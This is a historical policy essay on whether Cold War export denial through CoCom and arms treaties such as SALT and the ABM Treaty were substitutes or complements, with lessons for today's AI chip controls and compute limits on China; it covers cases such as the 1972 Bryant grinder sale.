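# Export Denial and Strategic Arms Control in the Cold War: Substitutes or Complements, and What Follows for Chip Controls and Compute Limits with China

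## The two policies, and what it means to call them substitutes or complements

During the Cold War the United States tried to limit Soviet military power through export denial and strategic arms control. Export denial means withholding goods and know-how from a rival so that it stays behind or pays more to catch up. Strategic arms control means agreeing to limit both sides' nuclear weapons, or defences against those weapons. Washington pursued denial with its allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris that agreed embargo lists from 1950 to 1994. It negotiated arms control with Moscow in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, and in the later negotiations that produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991.

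How the two policies affected each other is again a practical question. The United States and some of its allies now restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These chip controls are a form of export denial. In *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (2023), Marks wants Washington to organise a new CoCom to keep military technology from China. A compute limit, meaning an agreed ceiling on AI computing power, would be closer to arms control. It could cap the chips a country holds, its data centres or the size of a training run (the computation that produces a single AI model). A government that wants such a limit needs to know whether its chip controls hinder it, help bring it about or make little difference.

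A common account of the Cold War suggests that the two policies were substitutes. Washington began with denial, then gave it up and settled for mutual limits when the Soviet Union built up its missile force anyway. Some evidence supports this account. Trade controls did loosen during détente, the easing of relations with Moscow under President Nixon, and Marks describes the change as a retreat from an almost total embargo. In 1969, the year SALT began, Congress replaced the Export Control Act with an Export Administration Act, and Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991), interpret the new name as a sign of a shift in policy.

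Export denial did come before arms control, as the story says, but it continued after arms control began. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against ballistic missiles, came into force in October 1972, and CoCom did not dissolve until 1994. For more than twenty-one years, about half of CoCom's life, the United States was party to both a strategic arms treaty with Moscow and an embargo organisation aimed at Moscow. The loosening of controls did not follow arms control either. According to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the deepest cuts to CoCom's lists came in 1954 and 1958, more than a decade before the first SALT session. And in 1987, when the two sides signed the INF Treaty, CoCom was still refusing all exceptions to its general embargo for the Soviet Union, a rule that the National Academies'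 *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* traces to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no founding treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that any written understanding had ever existed. Officials settled its framework in November 1949, and it began work on 1 January 1950. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg started it. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953. Spain and Australia joined later, bringing the membership to seventeen by 1991. No member had a legal duty to attend or to carry out the group's decisions. The members also kept its proceedings secret, partly because publicity might have forced some European governments to leave.

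American aid held the arrangement together at first. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to cut off aid to any government that let strategic goods go to the East. No administration ever carried out the threat, and by the later 1950s it had lost much of its force because aid was shrinking and Western Europe's trade with the East was growing. The allies stayed in CoCom anyway. Officials in Bonn and Paris told the Office of Technology Assessment that they disliked much about it, above all American delays, but hardly anyone disputed the need to keep weapons technology from the Soviet bloc.

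The embargo followed from how the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) planned to fight. Wallerstein and Snyder explain that in the early 1950s the alliance chose to rely on better weapons because it thought matching the Soviet bloc's numbers of troops and conventional weapons was neither possible nor desirable. A lead in quality lasts only while the other side cannot buy or copy the technology behind it, so the choice committed NATO to what American officials called "technology denial" for as long as it kept to that strategy.

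CoCom kept three lists. One covered munitions and another atomic energy, and neither caused much argument, because the military use of the items was plain. Most of the work concerned the industrial list, which contained dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. In the 1970s the members divided this list by strictness. They agreed not to sell some items at all without special permission, to sell others only up to a fixed quantity, and to sell a further group freely so long as the exporting country watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale. In 1978 CoCom also wrote down what made an item "strategic". According to the National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991), an item qualified if it was

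- designed for military systems and used in them,
- unique technology that would give an adversary's forces significant help, or
- something in which the controlled countries were so deficient that in a war they could not close the gap within a reasonable time.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a controlled country needed a CoCom exception, which the members had to agree to grant. The request went to Paris, where delegates met weekly to discuss exceptions, and each government then studied the case at home. In Washington, the State Department chaired a working group of officials from the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the Central Intelligence Agency advising. They looked at the item's technical specifications, the buyer, the stated use, and whether the buyer could get the same thing outside CoCom. If they could not agree, the case went to more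 senior committees. The rules called for a decision within eighteen days, a deadline the United States missed more often than any other member.

Every CoCom decision had to be unanimous, but as the National Academies point out, this meant only that nobody objected. A government with doubts could let a sale through by keeping quiet, while a single objection stopped it. CoCom approved the great majority of requests, and most of the objections were American. Changes to the control lists also had to be unanimous, so one reluctant member could keep a new item off them. By the 1980s, less sensitive goods had easier procedures. For some, the exporting government only had to give thirty days' notice; for the least sensitive, it decided alone and reported the figures afterwards.

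CoCom could not punish anyone, and each member enforced the lists under its own law, with its own customs officers and courts. A government that wanted a sale could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead, though this happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. The United States went further than its partners by keeping the longest national list and claiming authority over American goods after they had left the country, so a French firm reselling an American component needed a licence from Washington. The allies resented this, and several passed laws against it.

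### What the arms agreements limited

Export controls required agreement only among CoCom's members, but an arms control treaty needed Moscow's signature and the U.S. Senate's approval. A treaty also required verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other was complying. Under START I, these included satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspections. CoCom members had to watch for smuggling and for each other's lapses, but they had no Soviet promise to verify.

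The relevant agreements are the five below. Their dates come from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, except the date the ABM Treaty entered into force, which comes from the Russian news agency TASS. Most of the details on SALT and the ABM Treaty come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023).

| Agreement | Signed | In force | What it limited | How it ended |
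|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land (1,054 American, 1,618 Soviet) and on submarines (up to 710 and 950) | Expired 3 October 1977; both sides went on observing it while they negotiated SALT II |
| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Missile defences: two sites and 200 interceptors each, later one site and 100 | The United States withdrew in June 2002 |
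| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Never | Missile launchers and heavy bombers: 2,400 each, falling to 2,250 | Both sides pledged to observe it; President Reagan dropped the pledge in May 1986 |
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km: none allowed | The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | Expired 5 December 2009 |

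Three of these agreements were in force while CoCom existed: the Interim Agreement, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty. The Interim Agreement was loose, since it did not limit bombers or the number of warheads, and so each side could fit MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target). The two governments signed START I in 1991, but it came into force only in December 1994, the year CoCom dissolved. The delay came from the break-up of the Soviet Union and the effort to return the nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to Russia, and had nothing to do with the embargo. The entry-into-force date in the table is therefore not evidence that mutual limits replaced denial in 1994.

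### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on security policy use the words "substitute" and "complement" loosely. The Congressional Research Service, for example, writes that arms control can be "a complement to, rather than a substitute for, military or economic efforts". This may mean that governments pursue arms control alongside other policies, or that arms control makes those policies work better. Both claims may be true, but they need different evidence.

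Replacement is the historical claim that a government dropped one policy as it took up the other. The dates refute this for CoCom as a whole. Washington may still have stopped controlling particular items because a treaty had dealt with the danger, and only examining individual cases can rule that out.

Two policies are substitutes if each is worth less when the other is in place, and complements if each is worth more. An umbrella and a raincoat are substitutes in this sense, even though many people use both in heavy rain. One can argue that export denial and arms control were either substitutes or complements in the Cold War. Suppose a treaty caps the number of Soviet missiles. Denying Moscow the technology for accurate guidance might then matter less, because there are fewer missiles to worry about, or more, because Moscow can no longer make up for poor accuracy by building extra missiles.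 Which effect is larger depends on the treaty and the technology.

Calling the policies substitutes or complements can also mean that one makes the other harder or easier to get. Export denial might sour relations so much that Moscow refuses to sign any agreement. Or it might give Washington something to trade away. This was the idea behind linkage, which made progress on one issue, such as trade, depend on conduct in another. Nixon applied it when he blocked several attempts by his own Commerce Department to shorten the control list, because he wanted better Soviet behaviour in return.

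Arms control can also affect export denial, through the allies. Some French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment in the late 1970s that CoCom was a relic of the Cold War and contrary to the spirit of détente. If agreements with Moscow made the Soviet threat look smaller, they may have made it harder to keep CoCom's then fifteen member governments behind an embargo. The evidence is thin, since the Office itself called its interviews impressionistic, the French had commercial reasons for complaining, and détente covered much more than arms control. Still, it suggests that arms control could have damaged denial more through Paris and Bonn than through Moscow.

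Two policies may be most valuable together even though pursuing one may make the other impossible to achieve.

### The test for complements

The claim about value has an exact form. Let V(d, a) be the value to the United States of a pair of policies, where d is 1 if it practises denial and 0 if it does not, and a is 1 if it has an arms control agreement and 0 if it does not. Denial and arms control are complements when

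V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0).

The left-hand side is what denial adds when an agreement is in place, and the right-hand side is what it adds without one. If the left-hand side is smaller, the policies are substitutes. If the two sides are equal, neither policy changes what the other adds. Rearranging the terms gives V(1,1) − V(1,0) > V(0,1) − V(0,0), which is the same test applied to arms control, so the test works starting from either policy. Economists call this property supermodularity, and *Complementarity and Identification* (2014) applies it to government policies that enhance or offset each other.

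Suppose, for illustration, that having neither policy is worth 0, denial alone is worth 3 and arms control alone is worth 4. If the two policies did not interact, having both would be worth 7.

Suppose having both policies is worth 9. Denial then adds 5 to an existing arms control agreement, more than the 3 it is worth alone, so the policies are complements. If having both is worth only 5, denial adds just 1 to an existing agreement, so the policies are substitutes. A sensible government still wants both, because 5 is more than the 4 it would get from arms control alone.

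The coexistence of the two policies therefore cannot show whether they are substitutes or complements. With these numbers, a government does best to keep both whenever the pair is worth more than 4. They are substitutes if the pair is worth between 4 and 7, and complements if it is worth more than 7. A government with an agreement should abandon denial only if the pair is worth less than 4. A historian who finds both policies in place for two decades can infer at most that the pair was worth more than either policy alone, and even that assumes Washington chose well. By the 1970s export controls had their own statutes, offices and defenders in Congress, and they might have survived from habit.

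The test also assumes that Washington can have either policy whenever it likes. That was roughly true of denial, given the allies' consent, but an agreement also depended on Moscow, so it matters whether denial damaged the negotiations. Suppose that without denial the chance of an agreement is 90 per cent. Giving up denial is then worth 0.9 × 4, or 3.6, on average. If the United States keeps denial, it has 3 for certain, and an agreement would raise the total to 9 if the policies are complements or 5 if they are substitutes. Keeping denial is therefore better on average if the chance of an agreement stays above 10 per cent for complements or 30 per cent for substitutes. Different numbers would move these thresholds, but denial can do more damage to the negotiations and still be worth keeping if the policies are complements than if they are substitutes. A government has to estimate that damage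 separately.

### What evidence could decide it

Economists face the same problem when they study firms. *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2006) uses two tests of whether a firm's own research and the knowledge it acquires from outside are complements. The adoption test looks at whether firms that do one tend to do the other, and the productivity test looks at whether firms that do both perform better than the separate effects would predict. The overlap between CoCom and the arms treaties is adoption evidence, and it is weak because it concerns a single pair of superpowers.

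Whether governments adopt two policies together is also an unreliable guide to whether the policies are complements or substitutes. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, show that several standard tests go wrong when something the researcher cannot observe affects the returns to both practices. In the Cold War, the common cause was often visible. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside, restricted grain sales, and refused licences for technology exports to the Soviet Union. The invasion moved both policies, so the rise in denial and the decline in arms control do not show that one substituted for the other. Similarly, a general fear of Soviet missiles could make the two policies look like complements by raising the demand for both embargoes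 and treaties.

A productivity test would need to compare American security under all four combinations of the two policies, and the historical record does not allow a fair comparison. The United States had neither policy for a few years after 1945, but the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 1949. The United States then had denial without a strategic arms treaty from 1950 to 1972, and both policies from 1972 to 1994. It had arms control without CoCom only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *Complementarity and Identification* notes that situations where several policies vary independently are far rarer than situations where one does, and this history contains hardly any.

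That leaves evidence about how the policies affected each other in particular cases. Evidence on value includes technical facts about whether an agreement closed off a route that the embargo could not, or made the embargoed technology more or less useful to Moscow. It also includes records of why officials kept or dropped a control while a treaty was under discussion, provided they cited the treaty as a reason at the time. Evidence on cost would come from the bargaining, if Soviet negotiators asked for trade concessions in return for a limit, American negotiators offered them, or an ally cited a treaty when asking for a shorter embargo list. An agreement that required one side to give the other equipment that was under embargo would be especially revealing, because the two policies could not then be carried out independently.

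Export denial and arms control can be complements in one case and substitutes in another. In consumer markets, *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* (2023) allows the same two goods to be complements for some buyers and substitutes for others. Similarly, one treaty may have made controls on computers more valuable while another made them less valuable, and an average over the whole Cold War could hide both effects.

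## SALT and the ABM Treaty, 1969–1980: limits on numbers, export controls on quality

The 1972 SALT Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers, while CoCom's industrial list covered computers, machine tools and electronics, which help determine how well a missile performs. If freezing the number of launchers made performance matter more, arms control and export denial were complements, whether or not anyone in Washington planned it.

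### What the agreements counted

The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could count them. A missile silo is large and does not move, and the Soviet navy built its missile submarines in a few known yards. Satellites could not measure the error of the guidance system inside a missile.

The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting new silos after 1 July 1972 but let them replace the missiles in existing ones. A Soviet silo that held a single-warhead missile in 1972 could lawfully hold a MIRVed one a few years later. The Nixon administration could accept ceilings that gave Moscow more launchers than Washington because the United States led in heavy bombers and MIRVs, which the agreement did not limit. American MIRVs entered service in 1970, and the Soviet Union had still not flight-tested one in 1972.

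SALT II closed some of these gaps on paper. The table sets the terms of the two agreements side by side.

| | Interim Agreement (1972) | SALT II (1979, never in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | Frozen at unequal levels | Equal ceiling, shared with bombers |
| Heavy bombers | No limit | Counted under the same ceiling |
| MIRVed missiles | No limit | 1,200, of which at most 820 on land |
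| Warheads on one land-based missile | No limit | No more than each side had already tested on that type; ten on a new type |
| New land-based missiles | Allowed, with limits on silo size and on heavy missiles | One new light type each |
| Accuracy, guidance, on-board computing | No limit | No limit |
| Means of finding enemy submarines | No limit | No limit |

The ABM Treaty did restrict quality, but only in defences: it banned the testing of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It left each side with so few interceptors that attacking warheads were likely to get through, and the remaining competition was over the number and accuracy of those warheads.

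### Why fixed numbers might make quality decisive

The argument that SALT raised the value of export denial has four premises:

1. SALT fixed quantity and left quality open.
2. Once quantity is fixed, quality decides who is ahead.
3. The American lead in quality rested partly on technology that Soviet industry lacked.
4. An embargo could keep that technology out of Soviet hands for long enough to matter.

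Missile arithmetic shows how the trade between quantity and quality works. Take one silo and the warheads aimed at it. Let R be the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, c the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land, and n the number of warheads the attacker sends. If every warhead works, a standard approximation for the chance of destroying the silo is

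P = 1 − 2^(−n(R/c)²).

Halving the error helps the attacker as much as sending four times as many warheads, because the formula squares c but not n. It helps as much as making each warhead eight times as powerful, because R grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield. An attacker who is not allowed to build more missiles therefore has a strong reason to build more accurate ones.

A cap on warheads need not make denial more valuable. Suppose R is 300 metres, denial doubles the Soviet error, and a treaty limits the Soviets to one warhead per silo instead of four. The last column shows how much denial reduces the risk to the silo.

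| Soviet error with denial, and without | Warheads per silo | Risk with denial | Risk without denial | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m, 150 m | 1 (treaty) | 50% | 94% | 44 points |
| 300 m, 150 m | 4 (no treaty) | 94% | almost 100% | 6 points |
| 1,200 m, 600 m | 1 (treaty) | 4% | 16% | 12 points |
| 1,200 m, 600 m | 4 (no treaty) | 16% | 50% | 34 points |

When missiles are already accurate, export denial achieves more with a treaty capping warheads than without one, because an attacker with no cap would send enough warheads to make up for poor aim. The two policies are then complements. When missiles are inaccurate, denial achieves more without the treaty, so the policies are substitutes. Western estimates put the error of the most common Soviet missile of 1972 at a kilometre or more, and that of its successors later in the decade at a few hundred metres. If these estimates are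 right, a cap on warheads would have made denial less valuable when SALT began and more valuable by the time it ended.

### Where the argument is weak

SALT I capped launchers rather than warheads, so the number of warheads kept growing as both sides fitted MIRVs. At the signing of SALT II in June 1979, the Soviet Union declared 608 land-based MIRVed missiles and the United States 550. SALT I had thus fixed only part of "quantity", because the number of warheads each launcher could deliver still depended on technology. If the West had been able to keep the Soviet Union from acquiring MIRVs, a limit on launchers would have nearly amounted to a limit on warheads. The case that export denial and arms control were complements is therefore strongest for equipment that might have helped Moscow build MIRVs.

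Gustafson (1981) pointed out in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, that the United States had bombers and submarines as well as missiles in silos, and that no single new weapon could give Moscow a meaningful advantage in the short term. Even a perfectly accurate Soviet missile could not hit a submarine the Soviets could not locate. If both sides could always retaliate, a lead in accuracy mattered less than calculations based on silos alone would imply, and so did an embargo that preserved the lead. The technology for finding submarines would have mattered more, and SALT did not limit it.

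The United States had a technological lead, but it varied by field. In computers and microelectronics, the Soviet Union trailed the West by more than a decade, according to the CIA's *The Farewell Dossier*, an account of Soviet technological espionage. Yet Gustafson judged that Soviet research in directly military fields was sometimes better funded and more advanced than American research. He cited William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research, who said in 1979 that Moscow might be putting five times as much effort into high-energy lasers as the United States. The Soviet weakness was in supporting industries such as materials, electronics and precision manufacturing, which planners had long given low priority. Those industries made dual-use goods, which are the hardest to embargo.

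An embargo also needed other sellers to cooperate. American high-technology exports to the Soviet Union came to $183 million in 1979, about a tenth of what West Germany, France and Japan sold it in advanced machinery. Switzerland and Sweden, which did not belong to CoCom, also sold to Moscow. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), described a middle position in the American debate. Those who held it accepted that a communist country could eventually get anything it wanted badly enough, but they considered denial successful if it made the country wait or pay more.

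### The Bryant grinders

People who think Washington gave away its lead in missile quality have most often cited a sale of machine tools to the Soviet Union. A long-range missile steers by gyroscopes, which hold a fixed direction while the missile moves around them. The gyroscopes in American and Soviet missiles of the 1970s ran on miniature ball bearings, and a slightly rough bearing lets a gyroscope drift. In August 1972, less than three months after Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow, the Department of Commerce licensed the Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont to sell the Soviets 168 machines for grinding these bearings.

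*Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a review of licence files by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that Commerce revoked licences for similar machines in 1961 because they could make bearings for strategic weapons. The report does not name the firm. Four months before the 1972 approval, the interagency committee on licences unanimously advised refusing again. Its members knew that foreign firms offered comparable machines and that a recent attempt to control them through CoCom had failed.

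The advice reached the White House just before Nixon left for Moscow, and he never adopted it. After his return, the government reopened the case, arguing that the Soviet Union could buy the machines elsewhere. Commerce sent a technician to a Swiss bearing maker, where he watched an American and a Swiss grinder run side by side and concluded that they were comparable. The Defense Department then withdrew its objection without asking whether anyone could persuade the Swiss not to sell, and the committee reversed itself with little discussion. GAO noted that this reasoning violated Nixon's stated policy, which ruled out foreign availability as an excuse when a sale would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware. The officials also knew that the grinders would probably ease the Soviet military's shortage of precision bearings.

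The Soviet Union began flight tests of MIRVed missiles less than a year after the approval. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, and others charged that Moscow could not have put the new missiles into production without the American machines. But Gustafson reports that by 1981 the intelligence agencies held that the grinders had arrived too late to play a crucial part in developing those missiles. The Soviet Union also already owned similar machines from other countries, and Bryant's were not the best on the market in 1972, since some American firms had switched to Japanese grinders. Edwin Speaker of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 1976 that reasonably good Soviet gyroscopes had flown on long-range missiles before the sale.

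The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives a broader reason for doubt in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. In his account, no single component explains a missile's accuracy, which depends on the whole guidance system and on organisations that wanted accuracy enough to pay for it.

Speaker's evidence also partly supports the charge. He said that even in the United States, makers of guidance systems rejected about nine in ten sets of bearings. Soviet factories could make some good bearings by hand and discard the rest, but supplying a large missile programme such as the SS-19 this way would have strained the whole country's capacity. Precision machines help most with that problem, because they let a factory make many good parts instead of a few. Gustafson thought that foreign grinders probably brought a short-term gain, perhaps mostly to civilian customers who had been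 using second-rate bearings. He did not rule out a military gain, but thought that any came from machines bought earlier from other suppliers.

Soviet attempts to build precision grinders at home bear on whether denial could have lasted. Soviet newspapers later reported that the Il'ich machine-tool factory in Leningrad had tried to build them in the late 1950s, failed and given up. Moscow paid about $75,000 for each Bryant machine and worried that the firm might stop selling for political reasons. At the start of the 1970s the leadership decided to try again at home. By about 1974 the factory had two machines of its own design and two exact copies of Bryant's, and all four passed a test alongside the American originals. Soviet output was 53 machines by 1977, 209 in 1978 and 234 in 1979, and the newspapers claimed that imports were no longer necessary.

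If those accounts are roughly true, a refusal in 1972 would have gained the United States a few years at most, and perhaps less if the Swiss had filled the order. But the MIRV lead lasted only about that long anyway. Because the Interim Agreement froze launchers but not warheads, it would have made refusing the grinders much more valuable if they had been decisive and Vermont had been the only place to buy them. Quality may have mattered more under SALT, but the grinders were not decisive, and the United States could not deny them to the Soviet Union on its own.

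### What officials did in the year of SALT I

The grinders were part of a general loosening of export controls. In March 1972 Nixon dropped American objections in CoCom to a foreign firm's plan to equip Poland to mass-produce integrated circuits, against the advice of the Defense and Commerce departments. GAO describes this as the first export of that technology to the Soviet bloc. In the same year the government licensed computer-controlled milling machines for the Kama River truck plant, the first goods on the CoCom list that it had cleared for that project. In 1970 it had allowed the sale of seismic equipment for oil exploration without noticing that the array processors inside, which analyse signals at high speed, were also useful for hunting submarines. The United States did not add array processors to its control list until more than ten years after they were first developed.

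In 1972 Washington was using trade to improve relations with Moscow, and the officials who issued export licences knew this. If the government had believed that SALT made export denial more valuable, it would have examined such sales more strictly.

As far as GAO's files show, the Nixon administration did not use export licences to bargain for missile limits. Between 1969 and 1971 Nixon three times refused to let an American firm sell 311 gear-cutting machines to Soviet vehicle plants, although CoCom did not embargo the machines and other countries could supply them. His officials looked for a political concession in return for approval, but the one they discussed was Soviet help with the Vietnam peace talks and the treatment of American prisoners of war. Nixon approved the sale in May 1971, the same month the two governments announced a break in the SALT deadlock. The files do not record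 why he approved it, so they do not show whether the two events were connected.

Something close to the argument for complements did have a following in one place in Washington. In January 1973 U. Alexis Johnson, an under secretary of state, sent Nixon the results of a review of CoCom by all the departments concerned. *Study of the COCOM System* (Johnson 1973) reported that every agency thought the embargo had made a valuable contribution to deterrence. The agencies also agreed that it was getting harder to hold together, and that détente and the new interest in trade with the East were adding to the difficulty. State and Commerce wanted to trim the list to what was strictly necessary. Defense wanted a campaign to persuade the allies that weaker controls meant higher defence spending, and argued that CoCom should change only in response to military relations with the East, not economic ones.

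The Defense Department's position implies that a good political climate does not justify relaxing denial while the military competition continues. This is compatible with the argument about quantity and quality but distinct from it. Johnson's memorandum, written eight months after the signing of SALT I, does not mention the agreement, and nobody in it claims that the freeze on launchers had made the embargo more or less important. Nixon upheld the CoCom system that June, according to the State Department's collection of documents from the period, *East Europe Regional*.

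### Computers, know-how and the 1979 Act

SALT did not cover computers, the technology in which the Soviet Union lagged most, so they are a fair place to look for tighter export controls. Washington instead loosened controls on the machines and stayed strict on the ability to make them. In March 1974, during the SALT II negotiations, the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) raised the limit on computers that firms could export to communist countries under a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits of data processed per second. Officials would review more powerful machines case by case and allow them only for demonstrably peaceful uses. The memorandum kept the restrictions on production plants, specialised programs and the means of designing and building computers and their components. It also replaced the stricter rules for China with those applied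 to the Soviet Union.

The reasoning was that a purchased computer becomes outdated, while a customer who learns to build computers can keep improving them. By December 1976 the White House's Council on International Economic Policy (1976) was telling the CIA that the memorandum had precluded the export to the Soviet Union of integrated-circuit equipment and the know-how for making computers. This is firmer than the 1974 wording, which said only that such exports would "continue to be restricted".

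A sale to the Kama River plant in 1975 showed how hard it was to export a large computer and still control its use. A Defense-led task force drew up ten safeguards, including requirements that the American company keep staff on site for four or five years and report how the plant used its computer time. The company refused to let its staff collect this information, because the Soviet authorities might have charged them with spying. As a compromise, a plant representative sent monthly reports to the American embassy in Moscow, and the company countersigned them. GAO could not establish whether the final licence contained all the safeguards, because Commerce had lost the document.

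The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after the task force's chairman, Texas Instruments executive J. Fred Bucy, rejected this approach for important technology. The task force thought that promises about end use could not protect know-how, since nobody can take back what a customer has learned. It ranked the ways technology is transferred from the most active, such as building a complete factory or training engineers, to the most passive, such as a trade fair. It wanted tight control of the active ones and quick approval for most sales of finished products, except "keystone" equipment, the single special machine that completes a production line and makes mass output possible. A grinder for gyroscope bearings could qualify in a country that already had the rest of the line.

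Bucy's task force said openly that the aim of export controls was to protect lead time, because a leader cannot keep a technology for ever. It argued that when both countries are on the same path of gradual improvement, the gap narrows whatever the leader does, and controls should delay only the transfers that would give the follower a sudden jump. When the leader has made a breakthrough, it should withhold every key element, since few people know how it works and the secret is easier to keep. This reasoning did not depend on SALT. It required only that the United States rely on better technology, which NATO had chosen to do twenty years earlier.

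The offset policy of the late 1970s supports the same conclusion. Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, and William Perry wanted to make up for the Warsaw Pact's larger numbers of tanks and guns with precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. They were thinking mainly of conventional war in Europe, which SALT did not cover, but the two were indirectly linked. The Soviet missile build-up had produced the rough nuclear parity that SALT recorded, so American nuclear superiority no longer compensated for NATO's smaller armies. The same build-up therefore led Washington both to seek limits and to rely more on technology.

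Congress moved more slowly in the same direction. The Export Administration Act of 1969 and its successors were meant to both promote exports and protect security, and for most of the decade, by Gustafson's account, Congress cared more about exports. In 1974 it required the Secretary of Defense to review exports to communist countries, as the White House aide Cole (1974) told President Ford in *Enrolled Bill S. 3792 Export Administration Amendments of 1974*. The Act of 1979 wrote Bucy's idea into law by ordering the Defense Department to identify "militarily critical technologies", but the idea proved hard to turn into a rule. The list of October 1980, which remained advisory, named dozens of broad fields, including polymers and videodisc recording. Gustafson thought that the entire Commerce Department could not have administered it as a control list.

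Carter signed the Act in September 1979, three months after he and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed SALT II. During those months, the administration sought the Senate's consent to the treaty's equal ceilings while Congress worked on stricter controls on know-how. This is the closest the decade comes to the pattern the argument predicts. The timing suggests a link, but officials justified the controls by citing the rapid growth of Soviet power and the leakage of skills through trade.

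According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, Defense Department studies from the 1980s estimated that free access to the controlled technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more on defence to keep up. The department had an interest in large figures. Even at face value, the estimates can't show whether denial and the ABM Treaty were complements, because that requires comparing the value of denial with and without the treaty. The studies estimated its value while the treaty was in force, and nobody made a matching estimate for a world without it.

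### SALT as competition, SALT as stability

Some historians doubt that SALT was meant to calm the arms race. John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that the Nixon administration used the talks to hold back the Soviet advantage in numbers while protecting American advantages in technology. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Green makes the related argument that American leaders did not trust mutual vulnerability to last and used arms control to steer the competition towards the qualities in which the United States was strong. On this reading, the gaps in the Interim Agreement were deliberate, and guarding the technology would have been the natural second half of the plan.

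James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) makes the plan look less deliberate. In his account, Nixon would have preferred superiority but accepted limits he could no longer avoid because Congress and the public had turned against missile defence. If Cameron is right, the administration competed in quality because that was the option domestic politics had left open.

Even if Maurer and Green are right about the purpose of SALT, that does not show that officials paired it with export denial. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, supported the agreements on condition that the United States pursue new weapons: the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and a cruise missile for submarines. He got money for all three, and he wanted to win the contest in quality by building better weapons. His department withdrew its objection to the Bryant grinders in the same summer. A country that expects to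 stay ahead by innovating has less need to hold its rival back, so modernisation may have been a substitute for the embargo.

Others think the purpose of arms control is stability. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which shaped American thinking before SALT, that potential enemies share an interest in making war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once both sides can retaliate after any attack, further advantages in weapons are of very little use. If Jervis is right, the United States gained little from a lead in missile accuracy, or from export controls that preserved it.

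The two schools would nevertheless agree on some exports. Both would withhold accurate missile guidance from Moscow, since this protected American silos and reduced the incentive to strike first in a crisis. They would disagree about equipment that made Soviet forces safer, such as reliable communications or better early warning. A competitor would withhold it, but someone who cared about stability might want Moscow to have it, because a government that trusts its deterrent has less reason to fire in haste. Whether denial and SALT were complements therefore depends partly on the technology and partly on what one thinks SALT was for.

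### January 1980

Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan through both arms control and export policy. On 3 January 1980 he asked the Senate to delay consideration of SALT II, and on 4 January he suspended licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet Union. CoCom then banned exceptions for Moscow.

The licensing of jet-engine coatings shows that export controls tightened mainly because Washington had become less willing to take risks for the sake of good relations, rather than because the military facts had changed. In mid-1978 an American company got permission to send the Soviet Union technical data on advanced metal coatings. The Defense Department had first advised refusal because the Air Force used the same products in its own engines, but it gradually gave way in what GAO calls a spirit of cooperation. In January 1980 the department demanded that Commerce revoke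 the licences. GAO found that the government revoked them on essentially the same information it had used to approve them 21 months earlier. The company had already handed over all the data by the time the licences were revoked.

The invasion of Afghanistan explains only part of the change, since both policies were already shifting. Gustafson saw the suspension of licences as the culmination of several years of dissatisfaction with export controls, and the Act of 1979 came before the invasion. SALT II was also already in trouble. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved it by only nine votes to six in November 1979, and ratification needed two-thirds of the full Senate. Growing alarm about Soviet power had been increasing support for export controls and weakening support for arms control, and the invasion reinforced both trends.

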